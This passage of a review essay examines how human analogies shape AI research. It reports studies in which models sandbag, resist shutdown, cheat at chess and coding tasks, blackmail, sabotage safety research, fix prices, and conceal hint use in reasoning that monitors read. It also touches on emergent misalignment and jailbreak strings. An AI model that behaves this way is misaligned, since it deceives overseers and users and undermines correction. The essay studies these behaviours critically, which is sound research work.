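Researchers who build AI systems use the human analogy too. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often this happens in the abstracts of 158,847 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024 that mentioned a system, network or model. In each sentence, they hid the words for the system and used a small language model to estimate which pronoun fitted the gap. They counted the sentence as anthropomorphic if "he" or "she" was more probable than "it".

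By their count, the share of summaries with at least one such sentence rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers about LLMs, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. The rise is more certain than the levels, because all of these figures are above the range of their chart of the same data, which runs from 12% to 30%. The method also measures wording rather than belief. A researcher who writes that a model "struggles" with a question may mean only that it often gets the answer wrong.

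Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned about the assumptions behind the words, and they discuss five:

- Models work best when they process language and solve problems as people do. Many models write out their reasoning in words, for example, although researchers have had some success with feeding a model's internal numbers straight back into it.
- A safe model has to reason about human values. Developers could instead write exact rules for a particular role, such as a teacher's, or borrow methods that engineers use to keep machines within limits.
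- Exams for people are good tests of models. These exams can miss faults that people don't have, such as doing worse on a task merely because it is rare in the training text.
- Behaviour that looks human has human causes. False statements by an LLM are commonly called hallucinations, which suggests a fault of perception, but the model produces true and false statements by the same process of prediction.
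- Talking to an LLM is like talking to a person. Chat windows encourage this, although carefully structured instructions often get better results.

The human analogy has been very productive, as Ibrahim and Cheng acknowledge. It helped inspire the methods of asking models to reason step by step and training them to follow instructions. LLMs also learn from human writing, so some likeness to humans is to be expected. They therefore want researchers to use both approaches that draw on the human analogy and approaches that don't.

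Their evidence shows that other approaches exist, but not that human words kept anyone from trying them. One of their examples is also doubtful. They say researchers split text into words and parts of words because this feels natural to people, and that splitting it into bytes, the basic units of computer storage, may work better. But the usual method merges the sequences of characters that occur together most often, whether or not the result means anything to a reader.

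### Scheming models and signing chimpanzees

The assumption that human-like behaviour has human causes matters most when the behaviour looks sinister. In AI safety research, scheming means secretly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares studies of scheming with attempts to teach language to apes.

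In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. On first seeing a swan, Washoe signed "water bird". She might have been inventing a name for the swan, or signing separately for the water and the bird, and no one could tell which from a single anecdote. The psychologist Herbert Terrace started a similar project with a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, but recorded every session and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange. The whole field soon lost its funding.

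Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In a famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that keeps out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

Other studies lack a proper comparison. In one, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. They warned that models might hide their abilities from inspectors, but the result also fits the more ordinary explanation that models follow instructions. In another, models told both to finish a set of problems and to let themselves be shut down sometimes blocked the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing a similar conflict in a harmless story, where a model must recommend one dessert but learns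 that another is better. If it wavers just as often, contradictory instructions may explain the shutdown result better than a wish to survive does.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to mental words that go beyond the findings. AI models can classify conversation transcripts as tests or non-tests with better-than-chance accuracy, and one paper concluded that the models often "know" when they are being tested. Summerfield's group replies that an image classifier can distinguish indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing where its own computer is.

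These criticisms do not apply to every result. In a study of chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of its games against a strong program, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating. They also do not claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future. Training often rewards something slightly different from what developers want, and the text that models learn from describes many human schemes. Summerfield and colleagues add that more researchers now use control conditions.

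Summerfield and colleagues' comparison of a model with an actor is less convincing. Playing a gangster reveals little about how an actor behaves at home, and they suggest the same is true of a model that blackmails someone in an invented scenario. But an assistant that plays a blackmailer while connected to a real email account sends real threats. A company deciding whether to connect it needs to know how often this would happen in ordinary use, whatever the model does or doesn't intend. Summerfield and colleagues are right that contrived scenarios reveal little about that frequency.

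The ape comparison is itself an analogy, and one difference between the two cases helps AI researchers. Nobody could raise the chimpanzee Nim again with one thing changed, but a researcher can run the same model thousands of times and change one sentence of its instructions, so the missing controls are easy to add.

### Whether written reasoning has to be right

Some studies of scheming rely on what models write before they answer. So-called reasoning models write a long passage of working, often with words such as "wait" and "aha", before giving a solution. Developers usually reward a correct solution and ignore the working. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that people should not read these passages as thoughts. They draw on many experiments, including several from their own group.

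In one set of experiments, researchers solved mazes with A*, a standard search method that tracks which squares it still has to explore and which it has finished with. They trained a small model on each maze, the record of the search and the final path. Because A* follows exact rules, they could check every search step the model wrote out for new mazes. Whether the steps were correct was only weakly correlated with whether the final path was correct.

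They then trained other models on swapped records, in which each maze came with the working for a different maze. These models found correct paths about as often as before, or more often. Accuracy was high when the training records were all right or all swapped, and dipped only when the researchers mixed the two. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the working may help because it follows a consistent pattern, whatever it means.

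The length of the working was also a poor guide to difficulty. A model trained on complicated mazes often produced enormous amounts of working and still failed when there were no walls at all. Anyone who could solve the hard mazes could solve one without walls, but a user who assumed that an AI system good at hard problems must be good at easy ones of the same kind would have been wrong about this model.

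The result also holds for ordinary language models in at least one case. When the group trained some of these models to answer questions, reasoning steps that contained mistakes led to more correct answers than correct steps did.

Millière and Rathkopf cite evidence on the other side. An LLM that must answer at once can do only a limited amount of calculation, and theorists have proved that many problems with several steps are beyond it. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit, and researchers who looked inside models found that the models use information from those steps. This evidence is more compatible with the maze results than it seems. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that writing out steps improves answers, and *Beyond Semantics* (2025), a companion paper, accepts that specialists may be able to discover how. Both deny that an ordinary reader can take the words at face value.

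The maze models were small and trained for one task, so they show only that correct working isn't always necessary, and it may still help. But Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment on larger models that also gives reason for caution. Researchers slipped hints about the answers into multiple-choice questions. The models often switched to the suggested answer, but their working mentioned using the hint in only 20% to 30% of cases.

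This matters to safety researchers who monitor models by reading their written reasoning. *Beyond Semantics* advises against relying on such monitoring in critical uses until there is better evidence that the words match the computation. Monitoring could still be useful if it sometimes catches a dangerous plan in the text, but innocent-looking reasoning does not show that a model is safe.

Users are more likely to make a simpler mistake. In another experiment by Kambhampati's group, people saw an answer they couldn't check, either alone, with the model's working, or with a summary of that working. Those who saw the working or the summary trusted the answer more, whether it was right or wrong.

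### What a friendlier chatbot does to trust

Many critics expect human-like design to make people trust AI too much. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested this on 2,400 people in six countries, varying both the chatbot's presentation and its manner. The most human version had a name such as Alex, used emojis, answered at varying speeds and wrote warmly. The least human version had a robot symbol and kept to the facts. All participants knew it was an AI system.

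The most human version scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale. People also wrote more to it, but the effect was small, at a quarter of a standard deviation. If the amounts follow a normal distribution, a random user of that version would write more than a random user of the plainer one about 57% of the time.

The researchers measured trust with a game in which participants could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot. The two groups differed by only 0.002 of a standard deviation. Participants also did not find the friendlier version more intelligent or competent, which may be why they did not trust it more.

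Some countries differed from the average. In Brazil, human-like design increased the trust people reported, while in Japan one version reduced it. With only about 100 people per version in each country, these differences are uncertain. The conversations were short and about harmless subjects, so the result may not apply to someone who asks for medical advice or talks to a chatbot every night. The researchers did the work at Google, which makes chatbots.

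Another experiment found the opposite. Mello and colleagues had 309 people use a chatbot whose wording was either more or less human-like. They reported that the more human-like wording raised trust on every measure. The chatbot's responsiveness to users' emotions accounted for the effect, so a conversation about food may have given a chatbot less emotion to respond to.

Reading about AI in human terms seems to matter less than talking to it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 815 people passages with or without anthropomorphic language, and the language made no substantial difference to their views of AI. A text about the dangers of AI did change people's views, so the experiment could detect a change. Years of reading anthropomorphic descriptions might still have an effect.

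Telling users that they are talking to a machine is a common remedy for anthropomorphism, but the wording can make the remedy less effective. ICLR Blogposts' *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF* gives the example of a chatbot that writes "As an AI language model, I do not have personal opinions". The "I" and the apparent self-knowledge may make the chatbot seem more human.

### Who gets the blame

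The Brookings commentary is about a different danger, that describing AI in human terms lets companies escape responsibility. A law that says an AI system "makes a decision" hides the people who chose the training data, set the threshold for a positive result and decided to act on the output. Brookings recommends that laws say a system "scores", "ranks" or "classifies", and keep "decides" for the person or institution whose act has legal effects. A law should say which contractor runs a face-matching program, which developer trained it, on what data, and how close a match must be, rather than saying that "AI verifies identity".

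Part of this argument depends on how readers react, and the evidence on that is mixed. For *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital. In one version the program "made an error when it recommended" a home cure, and in the other it was the company's tool. The students then rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

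On average, the wording made hardly any difference. The program scored 50 when the story presented it as an agent and 49 when the story presented it as a tool. The company got slightly more of the blame when the program was presented as an agent, scoring 72 rather than 69, but chance could easily produce that gap. Petersen and Almor found an effect only when they took account of students' experience with AI. Students with little experience held the program more responsible when the story presented it as an agent.

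Other studies found stronger effects. Petersen (2025), in *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, reports that anthropomorphic wording can make readers hold AI more responsible for both good and bad outcomes. Mello and colleagues found that people who assigned more responsibility to an AI system assigned less to the company behind it (a correlation of −0.68). That correlation alone doesn't show that the wording caused people to shift responsibility, since they may already have differed in their views of companies.

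People can blame an AI system heavily even when a person gave it the task. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They rated the system's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. The story did not mention the system's developer, so these ratings can't show whether blaming the system protects the developer.

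The advice about drafting laws is sound whatever the results of these experiments. A law that doesn't name the responsible company leaves a gap that lawyers can exploit, even if every reader knows that software has no intentions. But changing the verbs isn't enough, because a law could call the system a "scoring tool" throughout and still fail to say who must test it.

### Which harms researchers have measured

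Freire and colleagues sort 21 concerns about anthropomorphism into five groups covering knowledge, emotions, human independence, moral questions, and society and its institutions. For many of these concerns, researchers have measured a harm without showing that anthropomorphism causes it.

Overreliance on AI is a good example. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and let them consult an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. When its advice was bad, people were less accurate than those with no assistant. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to the wrong answer. But they did not vary how human the assistant seemed, so a plain search box might have done the same harm.

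Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found that people who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT were more likely to take its advice, while those who attributed more feeling to it were slightly less likely to. This suggests that "anthropomorphism" is too broad a category to predict trust, because believing that a system is intelligent and believing that it has feelings can have opposite effects. However, the study only measured people's beliefs and did not try to change them.

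Evidence about emotional dependence comes mostly from people who already use companion chatbots. Researchers who studied 582 posts by users of the chatbot Replika found that some felt obliged to look after its supposed needs, occasionally ahead of their own. Because people chose whether to post, the posts can't show how common this is. Among 1,131 users of Character.AI, those who used it for companionship had lower well-being, especially if they used it heavily. This may be because lonely people seek out such chatbots or because the chatbots make people lonelier, and finding out which would require following users over time.

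Some other concerns rest on argument alone. The philosopher Marchegiani argues that users who falsely believe a chatbot has human qualities lose some autonomy, because they follow social rules that don't apply to it. This is plausible for someone who stays up late to avoid hurting a chatbot's feelings, but nobody has measured how common or lasting such effects are. The fear that people will start to think of themselves as machines is also untested. There is some evidence against the fear that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about current problems.

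The evidence of manipulation is more direct. De Freitas and colleagues found that when a user tries to leave, some companion apps send messages pressuring the user to stay. They found none in one app, Flourish, so developers can evidently build a companion without them.

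## When human comparisons predict AI behaviour, and what the rival comparisons offer

Comparing AI systems with people causes errors, but it also leads to some correct predictions that nobody would make by thinking about ordinary software. In 2025, researchers trained an LLM to write code with hidden security flaws, and it began giving hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. This behaviour would be less strange in a person than in a program, since somebody who secretly sabotages a customer's software is probably untrustworthy in other ways.

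In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude, offer an explanation. They think we can reason about an assistant as we would about a character in a story, without assuming that the network producing the story is like a person.

### A character and its author

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, an LLM learns to predict how texts continue. People wrote most of these texts, often about other people, so predicting them well requires predicting what people do. In one story that an LLM helped to write, David secretly wants the same job as his former colleague Linda, so he gives her only a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story sensibly, the LLM needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues call the characters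 that an LLM can simulate "personas".

After pre-training, an LLM can already serve as a crude assistant. A developer gives it the transcript of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", and it writes the Assistant's next reply. In the second stage, post-training, the developer adjusts the LLM to make these replies more helpful and accurate. According to the persona selection model, this narrows down which of the many possible characters the Assistant is, rather than replacing the character with something of a new kind.

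Anthropic's plain-language summary, *The persona selection model*, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose goals and beliefs people can discuss even though he isn't real. In this view, the Assistant is as different from the LLM as Hamlet is from Shakespeare. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend thinking about the Assistant, but not the LLM, in human terms.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) traces the persona selection model to an older view of the LLM as a simulator that takes on one role after another. The persona selection model gives one role, the helpful assistant, a privileged place, but other roles remain available. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* recounts how, in February 2024, users of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot complained about having to call it "SupremacyAGI" and worship it. Copilot had no such name, but it often took on the role and demanded that they kneel.

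### Training as evidence

To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give the example's answer to its request. They expect training on the example to make the Assistant more like that character.

An invented calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the LLM starts with a 98% chance that the Assistant is honest and a 2% chance that it is malicious. An honest programmer leaves a security flaw in a program 1% of the time, by accident, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. After one training example with a flaw, the chance that the Assistant is malicious is

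(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 51%

After a second example, the chance that the programmer is malicious rises to 98%. But if the user had asked for the flaw, honest and malicious programmers would be equally likely to supply it, and the chance would stay at 2%. The same code should therefore have very different effects depending on whether the user asked for the flaw.

This way of thinking also affects how developers should train an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. They could reward it for replying that it has no instructions, or that it can't reveal them. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues would expect rewarding it to produce a character more willing to lie about other things.

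### What happened after the insecure code

In the insecure-code experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with flawed code and no warning. They then asked it about other subjects. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The retrained model advised a bored user to try expired medicines, for example. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

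They also trained LLMs on secure code, and on the same insecure code with the requests changed to say it was for teaching. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither version had the effect. The second comparison is more telling because the code was the same and only the apparent motive for writing it differed. But Marks and colleagues published their account a year later, so it explains a known result and did not predict it.

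The simple calculation also predicts too much malice. It makes a malicious Assistant nearly certain after two examples, but after 6,000 examples about 80% of the answers were still acceptable. Perhaps the LLM had learned a character that is only sometimes malicious. Marks and colleagues themselves think that treating training purely as evidence is somewhat too strong.

Later experiments found that the effect varies. When *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the training on GPT-4o, bad behaviour rose by 23 percentage points on a test of deception and by 13 on a general test of alignment. But it cites a study that found no effect in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese LLM. The paper also found that LLMs that had behaved better before the training got worse by a larger amount, although according to the calculation, a stronger initial belief in an honest Assistant should have protected them.

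In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect without code. After they trained GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance, its suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. They also produced the effect in another LLM just by rewarding it for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, so this suggests that the training drew on something the LLM had already learned.

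Further training on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the bad answers, but such fixes may be less complete than they look. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes LLMs trained on insecure code mixed with examples of good behaviour. The models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when instructed to work on code.

### Villains inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler patterns called features. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They then strengthened or weakened these one at a time and identified the ten with the most control over misbehaviour.

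In ordinary text, the most powerful of the ten features is especially active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the normal GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and weakening it made the badly trained versions behave better. Several of the other features are most active on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. An LLM that recommends robbing a bank may therefore be simulating a satirist rather than a criminal.

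In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open LLMs. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of a well-behaved LLM's answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for the features' likely origin and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Well-behaved assistants also seem to draw on existing characters. Researchers had three LLMs play 275 roles and compared the networks' internal activity. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds that role prompts can push AI chatbots*, the normal Assistant was close to roles such as teacher and evaluator, and far from ghosts and demons. Marks and colleagues add that the dimension separating these roles exists before post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly reports that researchers could detect emotion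 in networks' activity equally well before and after post-training.

Marks and colleagues point out that these findings may be biased. Features left over from pre-training may be easier for people to interpret than ones the network develops later. In that case, researchers would find mostly human-like features even if the network used many others.

### Three results from cheating

Human comparisons are less useful when several kinds of person might take the same action. In at least three studies, researchers trained LLMs to cheat on programming tasks, and the results differed.

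In one study, Anthropic found that a Claude model trained to cheat also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. It did neither when the training requests explicitly asked for cheating, much as a child can act as a bully in a school play without becoming one. In the second, Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment, but more deception and more sabotage of human oversight.

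Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published the third study in August 2026. They trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that this version cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot. It agreed to such requests only when researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

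Each of the three results is how some people would behave. Some people cheat because they are ruthless, while others cheat in exams but are otherwise decent. Any of the results is therefore easy to explain afterwards but hard to predict. One way to improve the predictions might be to ask an LLM that has had only pre-training to continue stories about people who cheat on such tasks, and see what else the characters do.

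Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, avoided the problem by choosing the character's motives in advance. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an example in which they first trained two copies of an LLM on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese and disliking Brie de Meaux. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other's to a concern for affordability. They then trained both copies on identical examples expressing those preferences. The first copy took more pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion. Since the cheese examples were the same, the difference must have come from the documents.

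### Mistakes that don't suit any character

LLMs also do things that no ordinary person or fictional character would. Marks and colleagues discuss several as "complicating evidence". Some LLMs with advanced mathematical abilities have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and some comply with a harmful request if the user adds a particular string of gibberish.

Marks and colleagues attribute a character's mistakes mostly to the author. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. In either case, the novelist is trying to write a believable character. The mistake would count against the persona selection model only if the novelist had some other purpose, such as passing a coded message to readers.

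This defence is reasonable, but it could excuse almost anything unless there is separate evidence that the LLM lacked the ability to do better. Such evidence exists for counting the letters in a word, because LLMs usually process text in chunks of several letters.

The comparison with an actor is harder to defend for one exchange with Claude Haiku 4.5. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model worked out that this was correct, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that it was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, as an actor might after receiving contradictory directions. But they also report a strong bias towards answering "No" to questions of this kind, and this bias could cause the mistake without any character being involved.

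Another experiment tested whether an AI assistant's preferences belong only to the Assistant character. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose Claude's task, with heads for a simple dice problem and tails for helping to poison a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the same LLM before post-training was typically close to 50–50.

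The Assistant's preferences affected what the user reported, even though the Assistant wasn't speaking. Those preferences may have spread to the LLM's other characters, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains.

### How far good behaviour carries over

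If a few bad examples can spoil a character, good ones might improve it just as broadly. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4. They used invented situations in which an AI system could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. These are the results of several kinds of training, with the amount of text in tokens (words or parts of words):

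| Training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of the special training | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the reasons explained | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising people about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last kind of training, a person faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. This was much less like the tests, but it worked as well as 28 times as much training on situations that resembled them. It also led to the best results on a separate, broader audit. Training on close imitations of the test mostly improved scores on the test itself.

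Claude misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI system a different name. This fits the persona selection model, since lessons about Claude should apply most strongly to a character called Claude. It also suggests that companies risk more misbehaviour when they rename an assistant for their customers.

Researchers at OpenAI got a similar result by rewarding honesty, humility and other good traits in realistic conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training* reports improvements on 44 of 53 tests, including some on subjects the training left out.

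Other attempts have been less successful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey wrote this despite being one of the three people who proposed the persona selection model. It is consistent with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who saw both outcomes in the same project. Training can change a character broadly, but a developer has to test the model in unfamiliar situations to find out whether it has.

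### A program, an alien or a library

People also compare LLMs with things that are not human at all. The insecure-code experiment is a convenient way to see how these comparisons differ. Here is roughly what each would lead someone to expect from it:

| Comparison | Expected effect of training on insecure code |
|---|---|
| Human-like character | Worse behaviour in general, unless the user asked for the flaws |
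| Rigid program | More insecure code and no other change |
| Alien behind a mask | Nothing definite, because nobody knows what the alien wants |
| Product of evolution | Some new drive that went with success in training |
| Library or market | More of the kinds of text that usually go with such code |

Someone who thinks of an LLM as a rigid program expects it to match inputs to its training data without understanding them. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) mentions a well-known related comparison, the "stochastic parrot", which imitates the form of language without reference to meaning. The comparison fails badly on insecure code, but it fits some odd cases better than a human comparison does. For example, when a user sent only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of code, as if it were completing a file.

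The alien in the second comparison is usually a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction. The LLM is the monster, and the friendly Assistant is a mask it might one day take off. There is some reason to take this seriously, because a system can pursue a goal skilfully without imitating people. Computers have learned to play chess and Go better than any person without seeing human games. As developers do more post-training, LLMs might acquire goals in the same way.

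So far, there is little sign of an alien when the assistant's mask is off. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format. It treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file, as an LLM with only pre-training might. But good behaviour is weak evidence against an alien, because one that always kept its mask on would be impossible to tell from a sincere assistant.

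Marks and colleagues also describe a possibility in which the network learns when to switch characters, without any larger plan. Suppose an LLM can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to make Alice lie or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth, so inspectors who looked for signs of a lying character would find none, even though the system would still be deceiving the user.

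In 2025 the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued that LLMs are a cultural and social technology, not minds. Like writing and libraries, LLMs let people use what others have learned. Markets do something similar when a price summarizes what thousands of buyers and sellers know. If an LLM is like a library, it makes sense to ask who chose its texts and whether their writers were paid, rather than what it wants.

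The library comparison can account for emergent misalignment: malicious code is on the same shelf as other malicious writing, and code for teaching is on another. The comparison is less helpful when an LLM acts for itself over many steps. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a simulated business for maximum profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Farrell and colleagues could reply that people wrote about such tactics first and that people set the goal. Even so, a rival trying to guess the model's next offer should think about ruthless traders, while an economist studying how LLMs affect writers' incomes would learn more from the library comparison.

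### What evolution did to people

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. In that sense it "trained" our ancestors to reproduce, but people don't generally try to have as many descendants as possible. They want things that used to lead to descendants, such as sex and sweet food, and many now use contraception. The AI researcher Nate Soares draws an analogy with AI, where developers may train a system for one goal and get a system that pursues another. The difference may become obvious only when the system is much more capable.

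This analogy likens human evolution in an earlier environment to an AI system's training, and modern life to its release. Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, objects that every brain goes on learning throughout life, from pleasure and pain and from its own wrong predictions, so a person in a modern city has a brain that learned there. In Pope's terms, ancestral and modern humans are separate "training runs". Their behaviour differs like that of two AI systems trained on different data, so the difference doesn't show what happens when a single trained system meets something new.

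Pope's objection greatly weakens the analogy but does not defeat it. The taste for sugar is largely inborn, so something from the old environment does carry over. Also, even in that environment our ancestors were not trying to spread their genes, because they did not know that genes existed. Evolution still shows that selecting for a result need not produce a mind that wants that result.

The comparison with evolution doesn't settle how likely this is for an LLM. Evolution could change only the genes, which build a brain that then does its own learning, whereas developers adjust the network's weights directly. By the time of post-training, an LLM has also learned the concepts its developers care about, such as honesty. Qi and colleagues trained a Claude model on badly designed tasks, and it learned to pursue high scores by cheating, which is something like the human taste for sugar. But it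 cheated mainly when there was a grade to win.

### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, thinks people should mostly stop using analogies to argue about its risks. He objects to comparing AI to things such as octopuses, engineered viruses, summoned demons and a baby chimpanzee that is charming until it grows up and attacks its owner. He accepts that such comparisons can show that a danger is possible, but he thinks they establish almost nothing about how real AI systems behave, while giving people the impression that they understand those systems.

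Barnett also argues that people choose the analogy to suit the conclusion. People raise golden retrievers from infancy too, and the dogs hardly ever attack their owners. Someone who picks the chimpanzee has already decided that AI is dangerous. Barnett prefers detailed arguments about AI systems themselves.

The best reply is that nobody can examine the systems in dispute, because they don't exist yet. Barnett expects future AI to fit into human society, and calls this a straightforward extrapolation from current trends. One critic answered that this is also an analogy, between today's AI and future AI, but its grounds are harder to see. An explicit comparison, such as one with chimpanzees, at least gives opponents something definite to criticize.

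The point about extrapolation is fair, but the two comparisons aren't equally good. Today's AI systems have two advantages that chimpanzees lack. Developers will probably build the next AI systems by similar methods, and researchers can run experiments on the current ones.

The choice between the two animals is less arbitrary if we ask, as Paul Bartha would, what makes each of them dangerous or safe. A chimpanzee remains dangerous after a kind upbringing because upbringing doesn't change what it inherited. Retrievers are gentle largely because breeders selected gentle dogs for many generations. The choice therefore depends on whether post-training changes an LLM superficially, as upbringing changes a chimpanzee, or deeply, as breeding changed dogs. Researchers can investigate this by training an LLM in one kind of situation and testing it in very different ones, and they can interpret the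 results without either analogy.
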